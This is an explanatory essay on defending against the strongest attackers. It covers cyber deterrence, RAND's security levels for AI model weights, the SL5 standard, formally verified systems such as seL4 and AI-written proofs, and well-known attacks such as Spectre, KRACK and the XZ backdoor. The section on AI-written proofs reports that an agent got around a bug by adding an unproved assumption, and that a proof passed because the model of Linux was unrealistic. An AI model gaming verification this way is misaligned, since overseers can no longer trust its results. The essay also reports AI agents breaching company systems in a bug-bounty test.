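Herley's condition for a worthwhile attack is that its gain, *G*, exceeds its cost, *C*. Deterrence adds a term to this condition. If the victim has a chance *q* of identifying the attacker and imposing a punishment that costs the attacker *P*, the attack is worthwhile only when *G* > *C* + *qP*. Suppose an attack would cost a state $1 billion and gain it $20 billion, and the punishment would cost it $50 billion. A state that weighs costs this way will not attack if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 38%, even if the victim's computers are easy to break into.

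The Board thought this would work "only because" top-tier attackers were "limited to a few state actors who have much to hold at risk", and because it was confident of identifying whoever carried out a devastating attack. It accepted that tracing an isolated intrusion could be slow and difficult, but argued that an attack big enough to cripple the country would need long planning and several ways in, and would leave clues. Having only a few possible culprits also makes it easier to identify the one responsible.

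Terrorists and lone attackers might not care about punishment, but they belonged to the lower and middle tiers, so the Board wanted ordinary defences against them. The strategy therefore depends on deterring every attacker too strong to keep out, and provides no defence against one that is also indifferent to punishment.

A threat of retaliation is credible only if the weapons would still work after an attack. The Board therefore wanted the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional forces to survive an attack by a Tier VI state. It suggested setting aside perhaps 20 aircraft, listed by tail number, from a fleet of hundreds and never using them for ordinary missions. These aircraft would be cut off from the usual support networks, which would make them slightly less capable on a normal day. The Board rejected protecting every system this way because it would be neither feasible nor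 affordable.

It also called for more spying on the organisations that build cyberweapons, because inspection alone would probably miss another case like Gunman. All of these measures depend on knowing who the attackers are.

### Deterrence after 2013

In *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), the Defense Science Board expected that, for at least a decade, Russia and China would be able to attack American infrastructure far more effectively than the United States could defend it. It said the United States would have to deter them mainly through **cost imposition**, meaning the threat of punishment. For Iran and North Korea, it recommended **denial**, meaning defences good enough to make a catastrophic attack fail. It doubted that anyone could reliably deter terrorists, and advised stopping their attacks beforehand or defending against them.

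The Board also described several ways deterrence can fail. Nobody believes that a country will answer a minor attack by a nuclear power with massive retaliation, so an attacker can do a lot of damage through many minor attacks, which the Board called "death by 1,000 hacks". A threat must also endanger something the other side's leaders value, which might be their citizens' prosperity or their own money. The United States had never settled how it would respond to a state that planted malicious software in its power grid without using it, although investigators had already found such software there.

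Two Chinese campaigns later tested these points. In February 2024, American agencies and their partners in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand reported that a group called Volt Typhoon had broken into American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war. It mostly used real logins and the administrators' own tools, so it left little malicious software to find. The FBI obtained court orders to remove the group's software from hundreds of American routers, and the agencies told operators to patch faster, add second login factors and keep better logs.

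The other group, Salt Typhoon, broke into major telephone companies, including AT&T and Verizon. It took call records and reached the companies' systems for court-ordered wiretaps. In December 2024, the US cybersecurity agency told senior officials to assume that attackers could intercept their mobile communications, and to use end-to-end encrypted apps. This advice applied the "assume breach" principle to the national telephone network. In January 2025, the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company it accused of involvement. The communications regulator also ruled that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but withdrew the ruling that November.

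American doctrine has come to rely less on threats alone. The Pentagon's 2018 strategy introduced "defend forward", which means disrupting attackers in foreign networks before they strike. In its 2023 strategy, the Pentagon concluded that cyberweapons kept in reserve do little to deter anyone by themselves. NATO's members agreed in 2021 that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together count as an armed attack, which partly addresses the problem of repeated attacks that are each too small to provoke retaliation.

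No state has openly carried out the catastrophic attack on the United States that the Board feared. Deterrence may be the reason, or perhaps no state has yet wanted to try. The evidence about preparation is clearer, since the threat of punishment did not stop Volt Typhoon from spending years inside American infrastructure.

### RAND's five levels for AI models

A foreign state might especially want an AI company's model **weights**, the numbers a model learned in training. Someone who copies them can run the model without its developer's restrictions. For its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies about how to protect weights from theft. The report lists 38 methods of attack in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery and military takeover. RAND found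 real cases of most of them.

RAND also defined five levels of attacker, which it calls operational capacities.

| Capacity | Roughly comparable to |
|---|---|
| 1 | One capable person working for days with $1,000 |
| 2 | One capable person working for weeks with $10,000 |
| 3 | Ten professionals working for months with $1 million, or an insider |
| 4 | 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million and a state's help |
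| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with $1 billion |

Each **security level** (SL) is the protection needed against an attacker of the same-numbered capacity, so SL3 should stop a criminal gang and SL5 a top-tier state attacker. Experts scored how likely an attacker of each capacity was to succeed with each method in a single operation against an average technology company. Eight methods seemed infeasible for capacities 1 to 3 but feasible for 4 or 5.

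The experts agreed much less about capacities 4 and 5 than about the others, and RAND gives reasons to think it has underestimated these attackers. Several national security experts said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public. The usual cost estimates can also mislead. If a browser exploit costs $500,000 to develop, a criminal has to recover that money, but a state may already have the exploit and can reuse it for very little. The cost of new exploits therefore restrains such a state much less than it restrains attackers in the work-averse model.

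AI companies also have valuable secrets much smaller than weights, including ideas a researcher can give away in a brief conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the techniques that improve AI systems. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The researchers list 44 ways to steal these techniques, and the experts they consulted rated many of the methods that rely on people as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

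Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly propose dividing knowledge so that few people understand a complete technique. At the top two levels, this could mean shielded buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. They say some of these measures might need government help.

### What SL5 promises

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe how a company might reach the highest security level. They wrote the draft for a non-profit task force that includes security staff from leading AI companies, and they mainly have in mind a company close to fully automating AI research.

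They would keep the company's most sensitive network physically separate from the internet. Within it, the weights would stay in **weight enclaves**, isolated areas that run only approved software and have a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the weights take up two terabytes and the outgoing link carries one megabit a second, copying them out would take about six months, however clever the thief was. This limit is what Carlini, Cheng and colleagues call a hard barrier. It protects algorithmic secrets much less, since a 30-kilobyte description of a training technique would pass through the same link in a quarter of a second.

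Under the draft, links between sites would also use two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic. Only people with the highest internal clearance could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to work in pairs.

Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" the strongest attackers. Their draft is a first version that mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and a company would need many others. They leave open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government, whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a capable attacker has poisoned, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand a state. They count a misaligned AI as a kind of insider and expect defences against states to help against it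 too, but the draft contains no measures designed specifically for it.

The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the task force is now building mock SL5 datacentres in coordination with AI companies. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

### Attackers that AI companies exclude

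Some AI companies have also said which attackers they don't expect to stop. In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called ASL-3. Under the company's policy, these should stop most thieves, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. The policy excluded sophisticated insiders and states that specifically target Anthropic. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

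Google DeepMind's 2025 framework matched protection to the danger a model poses. It recommended roughly SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for one that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 for a company approaching full automation of AI research, so Google's recommendation would not cover the attackers they worry about most. OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't list excluded attackers. It said that if a model reached its highest danger level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

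Two incidents in October 2026 involved attackers much weaker than a top-tier state. In one, Cathedral, a months-old security startup, ran AI agents against Anthropic's systems under a programme that invites outsiders to look for flaws. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got into sales, personnel and IT systems in that time through other companies' software. Cathedral says they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

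Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral's AI agents had gained limited access to its internal systems, but said they did not reach its weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had noticed some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data minimal. Anthropic found no evidence that anyone else had used the same flaws, according to Crónica Viva's *agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026).

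If Anthropic's account is right, its most important barrier held. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect meeting transcripts and internal messages to contain algorithmic secrets. The speed of the break-in also suggests that RAND's scale, which measures attackers in people and months, may need revising now that AI agents can do much of the work.

OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the FBI arrested one of the company's engineers the following week. According to the criminal complaint, a camera that OpenAI installed after the discovery filmed him entering the room and checking behind the television. The complaint does not say what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. OpenAI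 fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data. People in a meeting room may say secrets aloud, so a recorder there can capture them without anyone breaching a weight enclave.

### Two readings of the concession

Critics of worst-case demands can cite these concessions. The Pentagon has far more money than any AI company and is responsible for nuclear weapons, yet its advisers told it to accept "good enough" for most systems. If no military can withstand every attack everywhere, it is unreasonable to call an AI company negligent merely because a determined state could break in. The Pentagon's poor results against its own testers also suggest that ordinary improvements may be more urgent than protection against Tier VI attackers.

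The Board thought the United States could live with the strongest attackers only because they were few and had much to lose. It wanted the systems that deterrence itself depended on, such as the nuclear forces, to survive the strongest attack it could describe. This better fits the reading that defence alone fails once an attacker has enough money, skill and time, and that some other limit then has to hold. The SL5 draft suggests a partial exception, since a slow enough link could stop even a rich and patient thief from copying the weights in bulk, provided he had no other way to take them.

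The Pentagon also had fewer choices than an AI company has. It already depended on computers it couldn't fully protect, and the Board expected that dependence to grow. A company that can't protect a future model could delay training it, though a competitor might not wait.

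## Systems built to near-worst-case guarantees

The Defense Science Board accepted "good enough" protection for most military systems, but it wanted the nuclear forces to survive the strongest attack it could describe. Nuclear weapons already had to meet another severe requirement, never going off by accident. This is **high assurance** engineering, in which engineers seek proof, or something close to it, that a system meets its requirements. A few small programs have reached a similar standard, but until recently the cost kept almost everyone else from trying.

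### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. These demands conflict, because every switch that could prevent an accident is one more part that could fail in wartime. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the US Army resisted an extra safety switch on missile warheads in the late 1950s for this reason.

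On 24 January 1961, a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb. A single low-voltage switch, still set to "safe", kept the firing signal from the explosives. A Sandia engineer later pointed out that other bombs had flown with the same switch turned on, because of shorted wires or human error.

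In March 1968, weeks after a bomber crash in Greenland scattered radioactive material, the Pentagon official Carl Walske set limits on the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation. The limit was one in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident in a crash or fire. Some agencies had previously included the low chance of a crash when judging how safe a weapon was. Walske's second limit applied once a crash had happened, much as security engineers who "assume breach" design for an intruder who is already inside.

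The safety record could not show that weapons met these limits. Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* (2015) that no nuclear warhead has ever detonated by accident, and Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (2012). But even if each accident had carried a 9% chance of a detonation, 90,000 times Walske's limit, there would have been about a 5% chance that none of the 32 caused one.

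Testing has the same problem, because engineers would need about three million tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a part fails less than once in a million times. Wolfgang notes that this would use up far more parts than anyone would ever build for the weapons. Showing that a part fails less than once in a thousand times takes only about 3,000 tests. Designers therefore combine two such subsystems, which should fail together only once in a million accidents if their failures are independent. But if a common cause made both fail in one accident in 10,000, the weapon's failure rate would be roughly a hundred times the limit.

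To justify the claim of independence, engineers had to learn how the parts fail. Sandia's safety group found that fire could melt circuit boards and connect wires on opposite sides of a warhead. Its new design seals the firing components inside a metal barrier. Arming signals can pass only through **strong links**, switches that respond to a complex pattern unlikely to occur in any accident and lock permanently if they receive a wrong one. A hot enough fire would eventually breach the barrier, so the design includes a **weak link**, a component that the weapon can't fire without and that melts before the barrier fails. The designers don't have to predict every fire as long as they are sure the weak link will fail first.

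The new design spread slowly because refitting old weapons was expensive. By 1990, more than twenty years after engineers first recommended it, only half the stockpile had it.

Walske's limits cover malfunctioning parts, not people looking for a way around a switch. A separate standard from DoD, the US defence department, calls for "positive measures" against deliberate arming or launch without authority, but sets no numerical limit. One such measure is the **permissive action link**, a coded lock inside the weapon. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons stationed with NATO allies. Later versions disable the weapon after a few wrong codes. If a lock with a six-digit code allowed ten tries, a thief who had to guess would have one chance in 100,000 of opening it, however clever he was.

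The lock can't stop someone who already knows the code. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed in 2004 that until 1977 commanders kept the Minuteman launch codes set to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it.

### What seL4's proof covers

An operating system's kernel has full control of the machine, so one mistake in it can undo every other protection. seL4 is a deliberately small kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. It keeps programs apart and controls which of them may communicate.

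*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a computer-checked proof that the code of the seL4 microkernel does only what its specification allows. The proof relies on more than 150 statements about the kernel, such as that every reference it might follow leads to an object of the expected type. The team proved that no kernel operation can make these statements false. If they are true once the kernel has started, which the proof assumes, they stay true after any sequence of requests, including one that an attacker spent years designing. The proof therefore covers more inputs than anyone could test. Further proofs show that programs can't read or change data without permission, and that the compiled kernel matches its C code.

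Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took another 20.5, including nine spent on tools. Later proofs brought the total for verification to about 29 person-years. The team estimated that it could prove a similar kernel correct in six person-years. Before the proof reached the C code, ordinary use and other development work had uncovered 16 defects in that code. The proof uncovered another 144.

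seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described, that about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct, and that devices with direct access to memory don't overwrite the kernel. The confidentiality proof does not cover secrets that leak through how long an operation takes.

The specification also has to require the right properties. If the clinic ran its software on seL4, a hijacked booking page couldn't read the records program's memory, but it could still request every record if the clinic had given it permission to do so.

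Experience with another verified program suggests that the assumptions are the right place to look for flaws. CompCert is a compiler, which translates C programs into machine code, and it comes with a proof that the translation is faithful. The researcher John Regehr tested several C compilers with random programs and reported 325 bugs in 2011. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) notes that CompCert's bugs were in its model of the hardware and in a part the proof did not yet cover. Six processor-years of testing found no wrong translations in the part the proof covered.

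### A drone with the attackers on board

Fisher and her co-authors describe how DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested such methods in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme began by giving professional attackers six weeks with an ordinary quadcopter and its source code. The attackers learned to take control of the quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

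Researchers then rewrote much of the software. They proved that it was free of the memory errors many exploits depend on, and that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. After 16 months, the attackers got another six weeks with the complete design and source code, but could not break in.

For the next, harder test, the researchers used seL4 to divide one of the drone's computers into two partitions. One held the verified software that communicated with the ground, and the other held ordinary Linux and an unverified camera application. DARPA gave the attackers full administrator rights on the Linux side. The attackers destroyed the camera application during a flight, but in six weeks they could not get out of the partition or disrupt the drone's flight. Boeing's Little Bird, a full-size unmanned helicopter, ran similar software and also withstood the attacks.

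The attackers could not physically touch the drones in these tests, and DARPA assumed that the hardware was sound. Jamming could still cut off the pilot. DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacking conference DEF CON in 2021, and nobody broke in there either, according to Gernot Heiser (2021), one of seL4's designers. Six weeks without a break-in would be weak evidence that an ordinary program was secure, but here the proofs already covered every possible message, so the attackers were mainly testing whether the proofs' assumptions held on a real aircraft.

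### Certificates that few products earned

Governments tried to create a market for high assurance by certifying products. The Pentagon's 1983 criteria, known as the Orange Book, graded computer systems from D up to A1. To earn A1, a maker had to specify its design formally, show that the design enforced the security policy, and search for hidden channels that could leak secrets. Only a handful of products earned it, beginning with Honeywell's SCOMP. Customers were already testing Digital Equipment's candidate, a secure system for its VAX computers, when the company cancelled it in 1990 because it expected too few sales.

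The Common Criteria, an international scheme from the 1990s, replaced the Orange Book and has seven assurance levels. The few products that have reached the highest level, EAL7, are mostly very simple, such as data diodes, which let data flow in only one direction.

Buyers had reasons to choose other products. An evaluation could take years, so a product might be outdated by the time it was certified, and changing it could mean another evaluation. Ordinary products had more features and ran more software, and government agencies often bought them despite their own rules. Countries that accepted one another's certificates did so only up to EAL4, and since 2014 mostly up to EAL2, so makers gained little abroad from certifying a product to a higher level.

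The certificates also guaranteed less than their price suggested. Klein and colleagues point out that EAL7 does not require a formal link between the design and the actual code. They put the cost of developing and proving seL4 at $362 a line, while the industry rule of thumb for EAL6 is $1,000 a line. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, has an interest in the comparison and estimates that certifying the kernel at the EAL6 rate would have cost about $8.7 million.

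### Proofs written by AI

In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) described language models failing to prove a representative theorem from seL4, even after several rounds of error messages from the proof checker. Six months later, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), two researchers at MIT, reported in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they had used AI agents to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a teaching system not designed for verification. In November, Ebner (2026) reported in *SafeJIT* that agents had written and verified a small JavaScript engine. The proof shows that no JavaScript program can crash the engine, but not that the engine always computes the right answer.

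| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof and specification | Human effort on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, by 2014 | about 8,700 | 480,000 | about 29 person-years |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 | 1.6 million | two researchers, 102 days |
| SafeJIT, 2026 | about 6,500 | 485,000 | one researcher, four weeks |

If both MIT researchers worked full time, 102 days comes to a little over half a person-year. That is about a fortieth of the effort that went into seL4's correctness proof and about a tenth of the six person-years that Klein and colleagues expected a repeat to take. The xv6 proof covers several processors running at once, but unlike seL4's, it doesn't show that one program can't read another's secrets.

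*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) called language model fees for such work prohibitively high, given that verifying seL4 involves about 70,000 separate proof goals. Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions and also paid to rent computers.

Keeping a proof up to date also takes less work now, which removes an old objection to certified products. Each new version of xv6 broke many of the proofs, and the agents typically repaired them in 35 minutes. Other projects have reported similar time savings. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), one expert directed agents that moved CompCert and its proof to a different proof system in about six weeks. The original took three person-years, though translating a proof is easier than inventing one. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes a single researcher verifying a chain from application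 code to a processor design in five weeks.

People still had to decide what to prove. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent whether the work was complete. It told them the theorem about surviving a power cut was empty, because it assumed the computer got a fresh disk after every restart. The agents had recorded this in a long design document, which the researchers hadn't read in full. Another agent had missed a bug and added an unproved assumption that got around it.

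Ebner found a similar weakness in SafeJIT. The engine didn't check whether a request to clear old instructions from the processor's cache had succeeded. In the mathematical model of Linux, such requests always succeeded, so the proof passed despite the missing check. The same AI had written the engine, the model and the proof, and Ebner found the error only by asking a different agent to attack the claim.

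elspood wrote in 2022 that the formal proofs needed for real assurance were out of reach. For programs of several thousand lines, this is no longer true. Someone still has to check the theorem and the model of the machine, and for xv6's main theorem the researchers' own definitions alone run to about 4,600 lines.

### What a large neural network lacks

All of these systems were small or had a small part that protected the rest. Their builders could say exactly what must never happen and under what conditions, and somebody was willing to pay for the work.

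The program that runs a large neural network can be short enough to verify, but proving it correct would show only that the computer does the network's arithmetic as intended. The network's answers depend on billions of weights set by training, and nobody designed those weights to make a proof possible. Researchers have proved useful facts about much smaller networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues did so for experimental aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons.

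Katz's team could state its requirements as distances, angles and speeds, but nobody knows how to express "does what its developers would approve of" in physical quantities like these. Khlaaf and Myers West, in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that general-purpose AI systems lack a clearly specified use, and that society has never settled how much risk from them is acceptable. They object to AI companies choosing their own limits, because elected representatives and regulators helped set the limits for nuclear power. Sandia's engineers at least had Walske's figures as a target, which they had not chosen themselves.

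The conditions in which an AI system will be used are also unclear. The Pentagon lists the environments a warhead is expected to encounter between the stockpile and its target, while a chatbot accepts almost any text from anyone. Weapon designers found a way to deal with fires they couldn't predict because they could rely on the melting points of metals. Nobody has found a comparably dependable fact about how a large neural network fails.

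AI developers come closest to meeting the last condition, because they have plenty of money. Governments are also still paying for high assurance. DARPA (2025) reports that the HACMS tools have reached parts of the US government and industry, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* describes plans to try similar methods on military drones. AI developers may find time harder to spare, since a company that stopped to do this work could fall behind its competitors.

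A developer might instead verify only the barrier around the network, as the HACMS researchers did with the camera application. By the end of the programme, the helicopter had a verified geofence, a small program that overrode the other software whenever the aircraft was about to leave a set area. It worked even when a camera arrived with malicious software already installed. A geofence is possible because "inside this area" is easy to define and check. A similar barrier could limit which files an AI system opens or how much data it sends, but it could not check whether the system's advice was honest.

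## Attacks that broke their defenders' assumptions

Researchers found CompCert's bugs only in places its proof did not cover. Similarly, in several famous attacks, the defences worked as intended, but their designers had assumed something false. They had failed to account for a channel that could carry secrets out or attacks in, trusted someone untrustworthy, or underestimated the attacker.

### A channel left out

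*On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, describes a burglar who wanted to get into a hotel's office. Guards were watching the door, so he broke into the adjoining suite and cut through the wall. Gwern thinks hackers treat computers the same way. A program may have a rule against revealing a key, but an outsider can still measure other things about the electronics it runs on, such as how long they take to run it.

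In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), the cryptographer Paul Kocher showed that timing could reveal an entire secret key. Cryptographers already knew that timing could leak information, but intuition suggested that it would leak very little, perhaps the number of ones in the key. Kocher had posted a draft in December 1995, warning in *Announce* (1995) that quite a few existing products might be at risk.

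In the simplest version of his attack, the computer works through the key one bit at a time, doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. Some numbers take slightly longer to multiply than others, so an attacker who knows the messages and the software can calculate which messages would make the next extra multiplication slow. If the computer does take longer over those messages, the bit is probably 1. The attacker then reuses the same timings to find the next bit. After a wrong guess, the predictions stop matching the timings, so the attacker can go back and correct it.

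Kocher tried this on a desktop PC. With 250 timings, he could tell a right guess from a wrong one more than 85% of the time, and the PC did the work he was timing in less than two minutes.

Random delays are a poor defence because the attacker can average them out. The number of timings needed grows with the square of the noise. If 1,000 timings are enough when they vary by 10 milliseconds, making them vary by a second raises the number to 1,000 × 100², or 10 million, which Kocher considered too few to be safe. He recommended **blinding**, in which the computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before using the key and removes the effect afterwards, so the attacker can't predict which steps will be slow. Blinding adds only a few multiplications, but people were slow to adopt it. In 2003 David Brumley and Dan Boneh extracted a key over a local network from a web server running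 OpenSSL, a popular encryption library that included blinding but left it off by default.

Kocher later helped find a much more widespread leak. Processors often have to wait for data from memory, so they guess what the program will do next and start doing it, which is called **speculative execution**. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results. Kocher, Genkin and colleagues explain in *Spectre Attacks* (2018) that designers had assumed these wrong guesses did not affect security.

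Suppose a program has a list of eight items and checks that any position a user requests is on the list. The attacker requests valid positions until the processor predicts that the check will pass, then requests a position far beyond the list, where the program stores a secret. While the processor waits for the list's length, it reads the secret, say the number 9, and fetches entry 9 of a second table. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but entry 9 stays in the cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker then times how long each entry of the table takes to read and learns that the secret is 9, because entry 9 is the fastest.

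Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019) pointed out in a talk also called *Spectre Attacks* that the processor meets its specification throughout the attack. No specification had promised to keep the leaked information secret. Their slides quote a colleague, Mike Hamburg, asking whether speculative execution had any security implications. Google researchers discovered the problem independently.

Billions of devices had processors vulnerable to Spectre. Software could stop the processor from guessing which way each branch would go, but programs would then run much more slowly. Kocher and colleagues called any software fix a stop-gap until processor designs changed. Google's Chrome engineers concluded that they could not reliably protect secrets from other code in the same running program, so they relied on running different websites in separate programs. Attackers could read data but not change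 it, and they usually had to run code on the victim's processor, though a web page could do this. No major theft that depended on Spectre came to light in the following years, probably because thieves had easier methods. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover this kind of leak.

Proofs had also left a gap in Wi-Fi security. In WPA2, the main Wi-Fi security standard, a phone and a router agree on a secret key through a handshake. A 2005 proof covered this handshake. Other proofs covered the encryption that followed, but they assumed that no packet number was used twice with the same key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, of the Belgian university KU Leuven, presented KRACK, an attack that made a phone reuse packet numbers with the same key. It contradicted none of the proofs, because none had shown that such reuse was impossible.

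The router's third message tells the phone to start using the new key, with the packet count at zero. The phone sends back a confirmation. If an attacker blocks the confirmation, the router treats its own message as lost and sends it again. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the count to zero. Its next packets reuse earlier numbers, which is like reusing a one-time pad. An attacker who can guess what one packet contained can then read another with the same number. Radio noise can also cause the reset, but the reset does no harm unless someone is collecting the packets.

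Vanhoef found the flaw while rereading familiar code, when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that apparently nobody had looked closely at the handshake and the encryption together. He thought the combination was very hard to analyse, and also blamed the standards body for making its documents hard for researchers to obtain. One reader replied that a combined proof would have been easy, and that the flaw would have been exposed if the standards body had required one.

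Green guessed that the secretive process had cost industry tens of millions of dollars in this case. Manufacturers could fix their devices with software updates, but in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got past the first countermeasures, including the official one. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) proved that some later countermeasures were sufficient, using a model in which the attacker could exploit repeated numbers. In the meantime, an attacker had to be within radio range, and most websites' own encryption usually still protected what people sent them.

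### A trusted party that was not trustworthy

Customers of SolarWinds, a Texas software company, assumed that an update with the company's digital signature was safe. Intruders whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers broke into the system that SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network-monitoring product. Whenever the system built a new version, their tool swapped in a file containing a backdoor, a hidden way in. SolarWinds then signed the result. The signature correctly showed where the software came from, but not that it was harmless. Up to 18,000 customers installed the altered updates, starting in March 2020.

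According to the journalist Kim Zetter, the US Justice Department noticed suspicious traffic from its copy of Orion that May, but the investigation did not find the backdoor. In November the security company FireEye investigated why someone had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. It found that intruders had stolen its testing tools, and in December it announced that they had got in through Orion.

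FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy took over the internet address the backdoor contacted for instructions and used it to switch off many copies of the backdoor. This did not remove intruders who had already created other ways in. SolarWinds spent $18 million to $19 million on the incident in the first three months of 2021, and analysts put insured losses at about $90 million. Neither figure includes the value of the stolen secrets or the cost of the government's cleanup.

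The attacker who targeted XZ Utils in 2024 had first become one of the people in charge of it. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. The software engineer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021, someone calling themselves Jia Tan began sending Collin useful contributions. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to hand over the project. Collin mentioned his long-term mental health problems and said Tan might take a bigger role. By the end of 2022, Tan could change the code directly.

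In February 2024 Tan hid a backdoor in files that looked like ordinary test data. Part of the backdoor was only in the package that Linux distributors downloaded, not in the public source code. On some systems, the program that handles remote logins indirectly loaded XZ's code, so anyone with the attacker's secret key could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, was measuring the speed of other software when he noticed that failed logins were using too much processing power. He wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that a login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published a warning on 29 March, five weeks after the first altered release. By then, the backdoor had mostly reached only test versions of Linux. Debian, one of the largest distributors, went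 back to an older version of XZ and rebuilt the machines that assemble its software. Another developer's planned change to the login program's dependencies would probably have disabled the backdoor, and may have made Tan hurry. Nobody has publicly established who Tan was.

In February 2025 a North Korean group, according to the FBI, stole about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Several people had to approve any transfer from Bybit's offline wallet, but they all used the same web page to see what they were signing. The thieves compromised a developer at Safe, the company that provided the page, and changed it so that a harmful transaction looked routine. The same false screen deceived every approver, so their approvals were not independent checks.

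### An attacker stronger than assumed

An **air gap** separates a computer from outside networks. Iran relied on one to protect the control systems at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enriched uranium. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, crossed the gap on USB drives and in files that engineers carried. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that a mole recruited by Dutch intelligence had helped get Stuxnet into the plant.

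Stuxnet spread on USB drives, which a defender could have anticipated, since an infected drive had already reached classified American military networks in 2008. The effort behind Stuxnet was harder to anticipate. It used four Windows zero-days and was signed with keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, and its makers knew exactly how the target plant's equipment worked. It changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while operators saw normal readings. *On Seeing Through and Unseeing* quotes the magician Teller, who says a trick fools people when it takes more time, money and practice than they would be willing to invest. The bugs that the Soviets hid in the US embassy's typewriters in Moscow worked for the same reason.

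In June 2010 a small Belarusian antivirus company found Stuxnet while investigating why a customer's computers in Iran kept restarting. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. Iran kept enriching uranium, and its financial loss is unknown. Stuxnet had spread to around 100,000 computers but caused little damage elsewhere, because its makers had programmed it to attack only equipment set up like that at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

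The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 showed that many threat models had underestimated what an attacker with the companies' unreleased models could do. So far, the known result is a faster and more expensive move to new algorithms.

### How much these cases prove

People remember these attacks because they were surprising, so a list of them can't show how often assumptions fail. A fair count would include the assumptions that held, but hardly anyone writes histories of those. The full version of AES, for example, has withstood about 25 years of public attempts to break it. Kocher's timing attack, Spectre and KRACK became famous through researchers' demonstrations, not through known thefts. Most recorded breaches involve known flaws, stolen passwords or deceived staff, so a clinic should install its patches before defending against attacks on its processor's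 cache.

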